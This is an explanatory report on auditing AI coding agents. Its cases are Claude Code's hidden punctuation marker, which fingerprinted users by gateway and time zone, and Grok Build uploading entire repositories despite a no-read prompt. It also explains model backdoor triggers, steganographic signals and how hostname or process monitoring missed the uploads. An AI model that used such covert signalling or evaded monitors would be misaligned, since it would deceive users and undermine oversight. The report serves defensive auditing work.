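# Auditing AI coding assistants for backdoors and user fingerprinting

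## What can a coding agent do on a computer, and what would count as a backdoor or a fingerprint?

A coding agent is an AI assistant that reads and edits files and runs commands for a developer. It consists of a client, which the developer installs, and a model service, whose servers run a language model and answer the client's requests. One company often supplies both, as Anthropic does with Claude Code, but a client can also call a model that another company hosts.

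To be useful, a coding agent needs access to the source code, the error messages and a working command line, and it sends much of what it reads to the model service. An audit checks whether the agent also uses that access in ways the vendor has not declared. It might contain a hidden way into the machine, change its behaviour when a secret condition is met, or work out who its users are without their knowledge. Most of the evidence on how far outsiders can check comes from incidents in 2026 involving Claude Code, another coding agent called Grok Build, and the extension marketplace of the code editor Cursor.

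### One request, step by step

The language model never touches the developer's disk. It receives text and returns text, and the client does everything else. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* illustrates the cycle with a developer who types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The client sends that prompt to the model service along with standing instructions for the model (the system prompt), a list of tools that the model may call, and any earlier conversation. The job then takes four turns:

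1. The model's reply requests a run of the project's tests. The client runs them on the developer's machine and sends back the output, which shows three failures.
2. The next reply requests two files, the faulty code and its tests. The client reads both and sends back their contents.
3. The model returns an edit and a request to run the tests again. The client changes the file, runs the tests and sends back the result: all three pass.
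4. The last reply contains only text, with no tool request, and the loop ends.

The developer typed only six words, but by the end of the task the model service has received a test log and the contents of two source files. A larger job can involve dozens of tool calls, and every result is sent to the model service in the same way.

The replies deserve as much attention as the requests because each one can contain an instruction that the client will carry out. Whoever controls the replies can therefore run commands on the developer's machine, subject to any permission rules the client enforces.

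The requests also contain text that the developer never wrote. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the client adds project instruction files, notes about files that have changed on disk, and the attribution lines that go into code commits alongside the user's messages. These additions are harmless, and the model would work worse without them, but they would also be a natural place for a vendor to hide a signal.

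### What the client can reach

Operating systems mostly grant access by user account, so a program that a developer starts can read most of what the developer can. On a typical work machine, that includes source code, the keys to servers and cloud accounts, and the browser's stored data. Anthropic says of Claude Code, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." Claude Code starts with the project's files and version-control state, and can go beyond them with permission. An optional browser extension lets it access web pages.

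Antiy's *From Paper Preannouncement to Crossing the Line* ranks Claude Code in the middle of its vendor's products by how much they can see and do. The web and mobile chats rank lower because they see only what users type, upload or connect. Desktop agents that can see the screen, email and calendars rank higher, as does a browser agent that can act inside accounts where the user has already logged in. Antiy is a Chinese security company that writes openly from the standpoint of China's national security interests, so its judgements about motive need care, but this comparison mostly restates what the products are for.

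Permission prompts limit some of this. In Claude Code's manual mode, the client asks before it edits a file or runs a shell command. Recent versions start in auto mode, where a classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks the risky ones without asking, so the developer sees fewer of the individual decisions. In either mode, these checks cover only actions that the *model* requests, not the client's own code, which displays the prompts. As a harmless example, Anthropic's desktop documentation says that Claude Code sends usage telemetry from outside the agent's sandbox, the enforced limit on which files, commands and network addresses the agent can reach.

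### How data leaves, and how to stop it

Telemetry is the usage, performance and error data that a program reports to its vendor. Data can also leave the machine by other routes. Anthropic's *Data usage* and *Environment variables* together describe Claude Code's main connections and the setting that disables each one.

| Connection | What it carries | How to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Model requests | Prompts, file contents, command output | No switch, since the product needs them |
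| Usage metrics | Latency, reliability and usage patterns, without code or file paths | `DISABLE_TELEMETRY` |
| Error reports | Operational errors, to the outside company Sentry | `DISABLE_ERROR_REPORTING` |
| `/feedback` command | The full conversation, including code | `DISABLE_FEEDBACK_COMMAND` |
| Session survey | A rating, then the transcript and raw session log if the user agrees | `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_FEEDBACK_SURVEY` |
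| Web safety check | The hostname of a site that the web-fetching tool is about to visit | `skipWebFetchPreflight` |
| Feature flags | Settings that the vendor sends to the client | `DISABLE_GROWTHBOOK` |
| Updates | New program code for the client | `DISABLE_UPDATES` |

Anthropic's *Enterprise network configuration* adds a few more, among them account login, plugin downloads and a bridge to the browser extension.

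The name of a privacy setting can be misleading about what it does. When a company reaches Claude through Amazon's cloud, metrics, error reports and feedback are normally off by default. If the company also sets `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_NONESSENTIAL_TRAFFIC`, which sounds as if it covers everything optional, the client still runs a web safety check before fetching a page. The check sends Anthropic the site's hostname, but not the full address or the page. It has a separate switch, and Anthropic documents the exception clearly. Setting `DISABLE_TELEMETRY` to `0` also turns telemetry off, although most on/off variables would treat `0` as "leave it on".

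How long Anthropic keeps the data also depends on the route. It keeps commercial customers' data for 30 days by default, and some enterprise customers can arrange for no retention. It keeps individual subscribers' data for 30 days, or for five years if they allow it to be used for model training. Conversations sent with `/feedback` are kept for five years. Transcripts that a user agrees to share after a survey are kept for up to six months. Before uploading these transcripts, the client removes known patterns of keys and tokens but leaves source code unchanged. Outsiders cannot directly confirm any of these retention periods.

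The client also keeps a plain-text copy of each session on the user's disk, for 30 days by default. That copy is useful to an auditor, but also to any malicious program that gets onto the machine.

Claude Code is harder to monitor because it sends usage telemetry to `api.anthropic.com`, the same host that answers model requests. Blocking that host would normally cut off the model too, and a log of hostnames alone doesn't show which requests are telemetry. Kiro, a competing coding agent, sends telemetry to a separate address, which a firewall could block by name.

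### Remote settings

A remote setting is a value that the vendor's server sends to an installed client to change its behavior without an update. Software companies routinely use these settings to release a feature gradually or turn off a broken one quickly. Claude Code fetches its remote settings, which Anthropic calls feature flags, through a system named GrowthBook.

For example, Anthropic explains that on some plans the first session after an install can start in manual mode and the next one in auto mode, because the flags arrive during the first session. The agent then does more without asking, even though the program on the disk has not changed.

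Flags can also open a route for data. For example, a fetched flag turns on a feature in the client for feedback that the model drafts. Two people can therefore run byte-for-byte identical copies of Claude Code and get different behaviour, and someone who reads the program can find the branches without knowing which are active for a given user.

Setting `DISABLE_TELEMETRY` also stops the client from fetching flags. An auditor who sets it to reduce the traffic in a network log is therefore studying a client that runs on its built-in defaults, unlike the one most users run. `DISABLE_GROWTHBOOK` stops the flags but leaves telemetry on.

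### Two meanings of "backdoor"

The security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *backdoor* in its older sense, as an undocumented way of gaining access to a computer system. A coding client with this kind of backdoor might accept commands from a server that its documentation doesn't mention. To find one, an auditor looks for unexplained connections, listening ports and hidden accounts.

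The newer meaning comes from machine learning. NIST's *trojan* entry describes a malicious change to a model that seems harmless until a signal from the attacker activates the behaviour the attacker wants, and gives "backdoor pattern" as another term for this. The signal is called the trigger. NIST's *backdoor pattern* entry gives an image-recognition example in which a small square of white pixels makes a model produce the label the attacker chose. NIST's *backdoor poisoning attack* entry covers the attack that plants such a response. The equivalent in a coding agent might be a model that writes sound code unless a particular company's name appears in a file. The developer would then commit the flawed code, so nobody would have to break into the system.

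Ordinary client code can also hide conditional behaviour, for example with a single line that checks the machine's time zone. The second meaning therefore covers any hidden behaviour that appears only under a chosen condition, whether it is in the model or in the program around it.

Public arguments tend to blur these distinctions. In July 2026 a vulnerability database affiliated with China's industry ministry warned of a "security backdoor" in Claude Code. According to CBS News' *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool* (2026), the alleged danger was that the tool could send users' locations and identity-related identifiers to Anthropic without consent. "Fingerprinting" is a better word for this, because sending that data does not give anyone a way into the computer. It also fits the second meaning of "backdoor" only loosely. The client did put a hidden marker in its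 prompts that varied with the machine's time zone and proxy settings, but no outsider has shown that the model or the servers behaved differently because of it.

### Telling fingerprinting from telemetry

Fingerprinting means identifying or classifying users from traits of their machine, network or behaviour. The best-developed account of it is about web browsers. *Mitigating Browser Fingerprinting in Web Specifications*, published by the web standards body W3C, objects to tracking "without transparency or user control". Fingerprinting can happen without the user's knowledge, and clearing cookies or using a virtual private network does not stop it. A coding client can read far more of a machine than a web page can, so the objection applies even more strongly to it.

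The type of data collected does not show whether a coding agent is gathering ordinary telemetry or fingerprinting its users. When a developer has signed in to Cline, another coding agent, its telemetry names the developer's account and organisation. This identifies the user as exactly as any fingerprint could, but Cline discloses it and lets users turn it off. Millions of people share a time zone, yet it becomes a fingerprint if the client reads it to sort users and hides the result. Three tests distinguish telemetry from fingerprinting more reliably.

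A practice can be disclosed more or less fully. Antiy points out that Anthropic's privacy policy lists time zones among the technical data the company receives, but that the terms do not explain which signals the company uses for risk control or how the client writes them into prompts. A reader of that policy could not have predicted the marker. A general clause about "device information" should count as little disclosure of a specific practice.

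One test is whether users can switch the data collection off. Claude Code's metrics pass because a documented variable disables them. The marker was sent in the prompt rather than through the telemetry channel, so a user who had turned telemetry off had no reason to think anything was still being sent.

Zed, a code editor, sets a good standard for letting users see its telemetry. A menu item opens a log of the telemetry it has reported, and the public source code shows exactly what each type of event contains. Claude Code offers less, but its debug log does label the lines that concern Anthropic's own telemetry, which distinguishes them from the logs that a customer exports for itself.

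A practice that fails all three tests is covert, but not necessarily malicious. A vendor trying to catch people who resell its accounts has a reason to hide the signal it uses, because resellers would remove a visible one. But honest users cannot see the signal either, and from outside, a hidden anti-fraud signal looks the same as one with a worse purpose.

### Four places to look

Hidden behaviour could be in the client, in how the client is delivered, in the model or on the vendor's servers, and an auditor has very different access to each.

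The client is on the user's machine, where anyone can copy it, watch it run and take it apart. Delivery covers the installer, automatic updates and plugins. A clean review of one file gives little assurance if the vendor, or someone who has broken into its systems, sends certain users a different file. The model usually runs on machines closed to outsiders, who can send it prompts and study its answers but cannot inspect its internals. The vendor's servers are the hardest part to inspect. They receive the prompts, control the remote settings, keep the logs and determine which model answers, and users see only what comes back.

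Antiy grades its own evidence on the marker closely along these boundaries. It rates the evidence that the client contained the detection code as moderate to high. It calls the claim that the servers used the marker to block or downgrade users an inference, because outsiders can't verify what the servers do. It finds insufficient evidence that the mechanism amounted to spyware or code theft. That last finding carries some weight because Antiy is so hostile to Anthropic's policies.

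### Why absence is harder to show than presence

An auditor needs only one good example to prove that a hidden behaviour exists, no matter how many other versions of the program are clean. The auditor captures a suspicious request or finds the responsible lines in the program, then publishes the version number, and other people repeat the result.

To prove that no such behaviour exists, an auditor would have to test every condition that might trigger it, and whoever hides the behaviour chooses the condition. NIST's definition of a trojan requires a trigger that is rare in normal operation, so that users do not become suspicious. That rarity also makes the trigger hard to find through ordinary testing. If a client could check just twenty yes-or-no facts about a machine, such as whether it uses a proxy or whether a certain folder exists, there would be 2^20 possible combinations, a little over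 a million. Testing them all at one minute each would take about two years. A trigger could also be a secret phrase that no tester would think to type.

Reading the client's code can greatly shorten the search, because a condition in a program has to be written down somewhere. A condition that a model has learned doesn't appear as a line of code. Outsiders also can't read the code on the servers, and an update or a remote setting can change the client soon after the review ends.

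An auditor who finds no backdoor can therefore report only that one version of the client, with a recorded set of flags, sent nothing outside its declared routes on certain machines during a certain week. This result does not show that the agent has no backdoor, because that claim also covers every other version, setting, machine and week.

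## How was the hidden marker in Claude Code found, and what did it prove?

On 30 June 2026, three developers described the same hidden behaviour in Claude Code. If a user had set the client to use a server other than Anthropic's, the client could change the punctuation in one sentence of the prompt. The changes recorded what kind of server it was and whether the machine was set to a Chinese time zone. This is a form of steganography, which means hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary.

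One of the three, a Reddit user called LegitMichel777, announced the discovery as "spyware". *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests* (Thereallo, 2026) gives the fullest account of the code. *Claude Code Is Quietly Fingerprinting China-Linked API Routers*, by Vincent Schmalbach, traced the change to a particular release and reproduced its output.

### What the client did

Claude Code gives the model the date in a line such as "Today's date is 2026-06-30." From version 2.1.91 onwards, a small function triggered by the `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` setting wrote that line.

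This setting tells the client where to send its model requests. A company might use it to route requests through an internal gateway, and other people use it to reach a reseller or a different company's model. If the setting was empty or pointed to `api.anthropic.com`, the function wrote the ordinary line and stopped. Otherwise it made three checks:

1. It compared the server's hostname with a list of 147 domains. A host matched if it was on the list or was a subdomain of an entry.
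2. It searched the hostname for any of 11 keywords, mostly the names of Chinese AI companies and their services, such as `deepseek`, `moonshot` and `zhipu`.
3. It checked whether the system time zone was `Asia/Shanghai` or `Asia/Urumqi`.

The first two checks determined which of four apostrophes appeared in "Today's", and the third determined the date separator. Agentpedia's *The Claude Code Hidden-Signal Story, Explained* lists the bytes that distinguish the apostrophes, which look almost identical on screen.

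| Hostname matched | Apostrophe | Bytes (UTF-8) | Date in other time zones | Date in the two Chinese zones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither list | U+0027, plain apostrophe | `27` | 2026-06-30 | 2026/06/30 |
| Domain list only | U+2019, right single quotation mark | `e2 80 99` | 2026-06-30 | 2026/06/30 |
| Keyword list only | U+02BC, modifier letter apostrophe | `ca bc` | 2026-06-30 | 2026/06/30 |
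| Both lists | U+02B9, modifier letter prime | `ca b9` | 2026-06-30 | 2026/06/30 |

Four apostrophes and two separators give eight possible states, or three bits of information.

One of the eight states is the ordinary line, with a plain apostrophe and hyphens. The client produced this line whenever it connected directly to Anthropic, even for a developer in Shanghai, because it never reached the time-zone check. It also produced the line for users outside the two time zones whose gateway matched neither list, and versions without the function always produced it. An auditor who saw only ordinary lines therefore couldn't conclude that the client was free of the marker.

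The hostname checks were broad. The first entry on the domain list was `cn`, which matches every host under China's national domain, such as a university's gateway or a foreign company's Chinese office. The list also mixed apparent resellers such as `claude-opus.top` with large companies such as the retailer JD.com. A keyword could match anywhere in the name, so a European bank's internal test server named `deepseek-trial` would have matched. The time-zone check was much narrower because it compared names rather than clock times. A machine set to `Asia/Hong_Kong` would not have matched, even though its clock agrees with Shanghai's.

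Anyone who saved complete requests from that period can still look for the marker, but only in the raw bytes. Antiy warns that many logging systems standardise similar characters, which could erase the marker. Word processors can make text appear to contain the marker when the original didn't, because they often replace plain apostrophes with U+2019 automatically.

### Where the marked line went

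Claude Code sent the marked line first to whichever server the user had chosen, which complicates the claim that it reported its users to Anthropic. Someone running the client with DeepSeek's model would have sent the marker to DeepSeek. Anthropic would have received it only if the chosen server passed the prompt on.

The design makes more sense against a gateway that resells Claude by forwarding many customers' requests to Anthropic through accounts it controls. Unless the gateway rewrote the date line, each forwarded prompt would carry a mark showing which kind of gateway the customer had used. The same would apply to an AI company that routed its engineers' requests through its own server to collect Claude's answers.

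Schmalbach didn't capture any live traffic and doesn't claim that every gateway forwarded the marker. The code shows that the client would write the marker into its prompts, which it normally sends to the gateway. Whether a prompt then reached Anthropic with the marker intact depended on the gateway's operator.

### How developers found it

Thereallo was examining an installed copy of version 2.1.196 for privacy reasons. Its JavaScript was minified (a tool had replaced meaningful names with short ones and removed the spacing), but the logic was still readable. The file had Anthropic's code signature, dated 29 June, which is good evidence that the function came from Anthropic and not from someone tampering with that copy.

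The marker was inactive on Thereallo's own machine because `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` was not set. Reading the program revealed the marker, whereas a recording of that machine's normal traffic would have shown an ordinary date line every time.

Schmalbach traced the change to a single release by comparing neighbouring versions. In 2.1.90, the date line was a fixed sentence with the date inserted. In 2.1.91, a call to a new function replaced it. Schmalbach found the same logic in 2.1.92 and 2.1.196. The function's name changed from `fM4` to `Ola` across these releases because minifying assigns new names, so an auditor tracking a suspicious function between versions has to recognise it by its structure.

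The two lists were encoded in two steps. The first, an operation called XOR, combined each character's numeric code with a key, in this case 91. The second used base64, a standard way of writing bytes as printable text. For example, the letters in the entry `cn` have the codes 99 and 110. XOR with 91 changes these to 56 and 53, the codes for `8` and `5`, and base64 turns `85` into `ODU=`. Reversing the two steps recovers `cn`.

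The encoding gave little protection, since the program contained the key as well as the lists, but it did prevent a text search for "deepseek" from finding anything. Minifying normally leaves such text readable, so the encoding looks like a deliberate attempt to hide the lists.

To confirm the reading, Schmalbach reproduced the function's output for five combinations of settings:

- With no custom address, or with Anthropic's official one, the line stayed ordinary.
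- With `proxyai.com` and a Berlin time zone, the apostrophe became U+2019.
- With `api.deepseek.com` and a Berlin time zone, it became U+02BC.
- With `deepseek.cn` and the Shanghai time zone, it became U+02B9 and the date gained slashes.

According to Agentpedia, the security researcher Adnane Khan independently confirmed the behaviour in versions 2.1.193, 2.1.195 and 2.1.196. Many people could check the finding quickly because the software containing the evidence was already on every user's disk.

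The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* dates the release of version 2.1.91, which contained the marker, to 2 April 2026, 89 days before the discovery became public. The release notes did not mention the check. Somebody may have noticed it earlier and kept quiet, but ordinary users had no warning for almost three months, even though anyone could inspect the client.

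Antiy's English translation wrongly dates the controversy to March 2026. ifeng's *Anthropic回应Claude Code暗藏代码检测中国用户* (2026) dates the Reddit post to 30 June and reports that the post analysed version 2.1.196. Thereallo dated that version's signature to 29 June.

### Anthropic's explanation

Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the Claude Code team, confirmed the mechanism on X. The Decoder quotes Shihipar calling it "an experiment we launched in March" to prevent abuse by unauthorised resellers and to protect against distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Shihipar added that the team had since introduced stronger protections, had been meaning to remove this one, and would remove it in the next day's release.

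Agentpedia treats the March date as unconfirmed because no source quotes Anthropic giving it, but The Decoder does. A few days of internal testing could explain the gap between March and the release on 2 April.

The date of removal is less certain. Agentpedia gives the first clean version as 2.1.197, which Anthropic's *v2.1.197* dates to 17:56 on 30 June. Chinese coverage gives later dates. *偷藏3个月，Anthropic删除识别“中国AI”的隐藏代码，官方回应* (屠, 2026), on the developer site CSDN, gives 1 July, which would fit Anthropic's *v2.1.198*, published that day at 20:45. ifeng gives 2 July. Time zones may account for some of the disagreement. Neither set of release notes mentions the removal. The last version in which Thereallo, Schmalbach or Khan found the marker is 2.1.196, and comparing that package with the next two would show which one removed it.

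屠 also points out that Anthropic neither disputed the technical findings nor explained why it had kept the check secret. Because Anthropic did not dispute the findings, an outside auditor has no real reason to doubt that the developers read the code correctly.

Anthropic does have evidence of the problem it was trying to solve. In February 2026, according to Agentpedia, it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of roughly 670 per account. In June it told US lawmakers that the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models had run the largest such operation yet.

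Those figures come from Anthropic's own records, which outsiders can't inspect. *Secret Claude tracker shocks users after Anthropic's anti-surveillance stance* (Belanger, 2026) describes some independent support. Researchers at Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences developed tests for distillation and found substantial signs of it in most of the Chinese models they examined. One Qwen model repeatedly imitated Claude and sometimes identified itself as Claude. A model might pick up that name from Claude's answers posted online, so the misidentification is weaker evidence than it seems. Still, researchers at Chinese state institutions had no obvious reason to help Anthropic's case. Alibaba has not commented on the accusation.

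People also resell subscriptions. Belanger cites a *Washington Post* investigation that found some that normally cost $100 a month on sale for as little as $12.

All this makes Anthropic's stated motive believable, but it is little evidence of whether the marker worked. Shihipar didn't say how many resellers were caught or accounts closed because of it. Distillation isn't illegal, and leading US companies do it too, but using Claude for it breaks Anthropic's terms of service, which the marker was a way of enforcing. Anthropic and OpenAI want the US government to treat this kind of distillation as theft of intellectual property.

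### The objections to hiding it

Thereallo says the marker was "not a malicious feature" but objects to its secrecy in a program that can read files and run commands. Anthropic could have sent the same information in a labelled telemetry field, described it in a policy or mentioned it in the release notes. Thereallo argues that hiding it in punctuation instead makes Anthropic's other privacy promises harder to believe.

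Resellers would have deleted a labelled field, but Thereallo points out that anyone who knew about the hidden marker could defeat it too, by renaming the gateway, changing the time zone or patching the client. A serious opponent would do this, so the marker would instead flag developers with unusual but legitimate setups.

This second argument is slightly overstated. Most resellers are not sophisticated, and a large company would need every engineer to use the modified client every time. A weak signal can catch careless people as long as it stays secret. But once the details were public, any gateway operator could rewrite the date line, so Anthropic had the benefit of secrecy for 89 days at most.

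Schmalbach offers a better compromise, in which Anthropic could have told users that prompts may include information about how they were routed, without revealing which character carried it. Honest users would then have known about the practice, and resellers would still have had to find the signal. Anthropic could also have blocked unsupported gateways openly.

LegitMichel777 was more critical, calling the hidden transmission "a fundamental violation of user trust" because Claude Code can reach so much of a developer's machine. Belanger adds that the episode seemed at odds with Anthropic's refusal to let the US government use Claude for surveillance of people in the United States. Other developers were less concerned. Agentpedia reports that the main Reddit thread had an upvote ratio of only 0.73, and that its most popular comment dismissed the data as trivial compared with what ordinary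 software collects.

### Alibaba's ban and China's warning

Alibaba was the first to act, banning employees from using Claude Code at work on 3 July. Belanger quotes a company memo that says the tool has "back-door risks" and puts it on a list of high-risk software. Alibaba also had other reasons to avoid the tool. Anthropic had accused the company of distillation only weeks earlier, and one of its corporate domains, `alibaba-inc.com`, was on the hidden list. An anonymous source told Reuters that Alibaba could face legal and compliance risks if it were caught breaking Anthropic's terms. The ban is good evidence of how Alibaba judged its own position, but it adds no technical evidence.

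China's National Vulnerability Database published its warning on 8 July. The Express Tribune's *China issues 'backdoor' security alert over Anthropic's Claude Code* (2026), a Reuters report, gives the affected versions as 2.1.91 through 2.1.196, which matches the developers' findings. CBS News reports that the database called the threat "severe" and advised users to uninstall the client or upgrade to a version without the code. The database also urged organisations to monitor their network traffic more closely.

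The database's claim about locations and identity-related identifiers is harder to match to the code. The marker's only location data was a yes-or-no answer about two time zones. The marker contained no name, account number or network address.

One detail in the code that Thereallo published might explain the mention of identifiers. The part of the program that added the date to the prompt could also add the sentence "The user's email address is", followed by the address. This identifier was in plain words and separate from the hidden marker. Anthropic would normally know a signed-in customer's address already, so the disclosure matters more when the prompt goes to a third-party gateway, which might not. Press accounts do not specify which identifiers the database's warning referred to.

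Anthropic replied that it had never authorised people in China to use Claude Code, according to Chow (2026), in *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks*. This is relevant to whether those users had any right to the service, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic didn't disclose the marker to everyone else. In Schmalbach's test with `proxyai.com`, the function marked the date line because of the gateway alone, even though the time zone was set to Berlin.

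### What the evidence supports

Antiy's evidence table is useful because it grades each claim separately, while public arguments tended to combine them. The following four claims concern the marker.

| Claim | Antiy's grade | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The client detected these conditions and wrote the marker | Moderate to high | Reverse engineering of particular versions |
| The mechanism raises problems of transparency and trust | Strong | The marker bypassed normal telemetry, and users could not audit it |
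| The servers used the marker to block, downgrade or reroute users | Inference | Outsiders cannot see the server-side process |
| The mechanism amounts to malicious spyware or code theft | Insufficient | No public evidence that it took anything beyond the marker |

The first grade now looks too cautious. Several people found the same code in the versions they checked, one of them reproduced its output, and an Anthropic engineer confirmed its purpose, so there is little left to dispute about the code in those versions.

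The third claim combines the question of whether Anthropic's servers read the marker with the question of what Anthropic did next. Shihipar's explanation that the marker was meant to catch resellers makes it likely that the servers read it at some point, since it would have been useless otherwise. What Anthropic did next is unknown. It might have closed accounts, reviewed them by hand, or only counted the marked prompts. Antiy also compares the marker with research on models trained to misbehave when a prompt contains a trigger, but nobody has shown that Claude answered marked prompts differently.

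Some users thought the marker had led to account bans. Huxiu's *Claude Code 被曝用隐写术标记中国用户 引发隐私信任危机* (2026) includes a commentary that connects it with a wave of bans in China that same week. The commentator had just lost one of two paid accounts. The timing is suggestive, but the marker could have contributed only to bans on accounts whose traffic came through a custom gateway. When a subscriber connected directly to Anthropic, even through a virtual private network, Claude Code wrote the ordinary date line regardless of time zone, so a ban on that subscriber must have relied on other information, such as payment details or network addresses.

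The marker does not support the claim of code theft. Claude Code sends source code to the model service as part of its normal work, and the marker did not change which files it sent.

### Spyware, backdoor or fingerprint?

"Spyware-like", the term used in Semafor's *Anthropic rolls back China tracking code* (2026), is a fairer description of the marker than "spyware". The full word has some basis if it means any software that secretly collects information about its user and sends it elsewhere, but most people will imagine a program that copies their files or records what they type. The marker's hidden data was three bits about a gateway and a time zone. Schmalbach and Antiy, who have very different attitudes towards Anthropic, both looked at the code and decided against calling it spyware.

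"Backdoor" fits less well in its usual sense of hidden access. Penligent, a security vendor, notes that the evidence does not show a secret command line on developers' machines. Claude Code's main function openly includes letting the model service request commands, and the marker did not extend that power. The word is technically defensible in the broader sense of concealed behaviour with a trigger, since a custom address switched the checks on, but the resulting behaviour was a change of punctuation. Antiy prefers the phrase "backdoor risk", which is a judgement about what a vendor with this much access could do in future. That concern is reasonable, and it would also apply to a closed-source coding agent without a marker.

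"Fingerprinting" is the best of the three terms, if it means classifying users rather than identifying them. Three bits can sort people into at most eight groups, while singling out one person among a million takes about 20 bits. Anthropic could combine the marker with an account name or a network address, but nearly all the identifying information would come from the name or address. Schmalbach's term, "covert route fingerprinting", is more exact because two of the three checks concerned the route a request took, and only the time zone described the user's machine.

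## What can be learned from watching network traffic?

Reading the program revealed the marker in Claude Code, which a recording of most users' traffic would have missed. Twelve days later, a recording of traffic showed that Grok Build, xAI's coding agent, was copying whole projects to a storage server, including a file that the user had told it not to open. (xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now belongs to SpaceX and also uses the name SpaceXAI.)

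A recording can prove this kind of copying almost beyond dispute, because the copied file is in it.

### Reading encrypted traffic

Coding agents encrypt their connections with TLS, the protocol that protects ordinary websites. Someone watching the network can normally see the server's hostname, the time and the amount of data, but they can't read the contents of a request or the full address it goes to.

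Sometimes knowing which servers a tool connects to is enough to work out what it is doing. In *Inspecting Claude Code's Network Traffic with Linux Namespaces and MITM Proxying*, McCanna wanted to know whether Claude Code downloads web pages itself or asks Anthropic's servers to do it. When the tool fetched a page from `example.com`, the machine opened eight connections to `api.anthropic.com`, three to an add-on server that McCanna had configured, one to the logging company Datadog, and one to `example.com`. The last connection showed, without any decryption, that the client downloads pages directly.

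To find out what a request contains, an auditor uses traffic interception, which means decrypting a program's traffic by routing it through a proxy that the machine trusts. It works as follows:

1. The auditor installs a proxy such as mitmproxy. On its first run, the proxy creates a certificate authority, a key that can sign certificates for any website.
2. The auditor adds that authority to the list that the machine trusts.
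3. The auditor starts the coding agent with a setting, usually `HTTPS_PROXY`, that sends its connections to the proxy.
4. When the client asks for the vendor's server, the proxy presents a certificate in that server's name, which it has just signed. The client accepts the certificate and encrypts its request so that the proxy can read it.
5. The proxy saves the request, encrypts it again and forwards it to the real server. The reply returns by the same route.

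The encryption still works as designed. The method requires the auditor to control the machine, so outsiders can use it on a client but not on a vendor's servers.

### The Grok Build experiment

In *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI*, independent researcher cereblab (2026) intercepted traffic from version 0.2.93 of the tool on a Mac, using an ordinary consumer account. The test projects contained canaries, unique strings planted in files. If a canary turns up elsewhere, something must have copied the file that held it.

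In the first test, the agent read a file containing a fake API key and a fake database password. Both appeared unaltered in a 48,070-byte request to the model service. A cloud agent has to send the files it reads, but the client had not removed the secrets first, and it also packed them into a session archive intended for a separate storage address. The client might still have had a filter for well-known key formats, since the fake values didn't look like real keys.

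In the second test, cereblab put a canary in a file of a real project and gave the agent this prompt: "Reply with exactly: OK. Do not read or open any files." The client then sent 152,102 bytes to the storage address, and the server accepted them. The upload was a Git bundle, a single file that packs a project with its saved history. Running `git clone` on the captured bundle rebuilt the project with 47 files and four past versions, including the unread file with its canary intact. The same test on an unrelated project produced a 31,743-byte bundle that contained that project's canary.

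Penligent's *Grok Build CLI Repository Uploads, What the Wire Capture Proved* explains why this result is hard to dispute. The text of the file was recovered from the bundle, so the bundle must have held more than filenames or checksums. It also could not have been a temporary copy that never left the machine, because cereblab took it from a request that the server had accepted.

The Git bundle contains the project's history as well as its current files, so it would still include a password that a developer saved to the project in January and deleted in February. A Git bundle does not normally include files that the developer never added to Git.

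Some users reported wider copying. Commenting on the study, a user called wetlink reported running the identical program on a second Mac and finding 339 uploads in the client's log, across four projects. In one session, the "project" was the user's entire home directory. The log recorded uploads the client had queued, which is weaker evidence than a captured request. Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, quotes another user who reported seeing the tool upload SSH keys and a password manager's database.

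The Stochastic Parrot's *Grok Build Uploaded Repos on a No-Read Prompt* (2026) points out that the network capture doesn't show that the model disobeyed its instructions, although many people concluded that it had. In a control run with nearly the same prompt, an unread file's canary appeared in none of the model requests. The client's code bundled the repository, so neither a careful prompt nor a permission check on the model's actions would have prevented it.

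### Counting the bytes

To see how large the uploads could get, cereblab made a project of about 12 GB of random data, which compression can't shrink, and recorded a session in which the agent read none of it.

| Traffic | Requests | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Model requests | 5 | 196,705 (192 KB) |
| Large storage uploads | 73 | 5,476,083,317 (5.10 GiB) |

Dividing the second figure by the first gives about 27,800. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* gives 26,000, apparently because it used rounded figures.

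The ratio would have been larger for a larger project, so it doesn't measure how much unnecessary data Grok Build sent in general. It does rule out the innocent explanation that the storage uploads were a second copy of what the model had read, because 5 GiB of random data can't fit into 192 KB of model requests. The uploads also continued after the account hit its usage limit and the model service began refusing requests.

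cereblab stopped recording while the client was still uploading. The test therefore proves that at least 5.10 GiB left the machine, but not that the whole 12 GB did.

When cereblab turned off Grok Build's "Improve the model" setting, the client still uploaded the whole project, and the server's settings still included `trace_upload_enabled: true`. "Improve the model" controlled whether xAI could train on the data, not whether the data left the machine.

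The study lists what it did not prove. It contains no evidence that xAI trained on the code. cereblab looked for a description of the uploads only in the installation script and the quickstart guide, so xAI might have disclosed them elsewhere. The study did not test every type of account, or files that Git is configured to ignore. cereblab also lost the logs of three smaller size tests, including one in which the client sent data straight to Google's storage servers. These gaps do not weaken the evidence from the two recovered bundles.

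### The measurement that missed the uploads

cereblab had at first reached the opposite conclusion. An early measurement used `nettop`, a Mac tool that shows how much data each process sends. For Grok Build's process it showed less than 1 MB, so cereblab concluded that the large uploads were failing and that the client was deleting them locally.

That was wrong for two reasons. A separate process handled the uploads, so their traffic did not count towards the process that cereblab was watching. Some uploads also went directly to Google's servers through pre-authorised links, so a filter for xAI's hostnames would have missed them.

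cereblab retracted a second argument too. The client kept pending uploads in a folder, and an early draft had treated the emptying of that folder as proof that the uploads had succeeded. But the client also emptied it when it gave up on an upload.

Companies that monitor coding agents by process or hostname could easily repeat the first mistake. Google's storage servers host data for many ordinary services, so a firewall is likely to allow connections to them. When Grok Build did upload through xAI, it used `cli-chat-proxy.grok.com`, the same host that answered its model requests, so a log of hostnames would have shown one expected destination.

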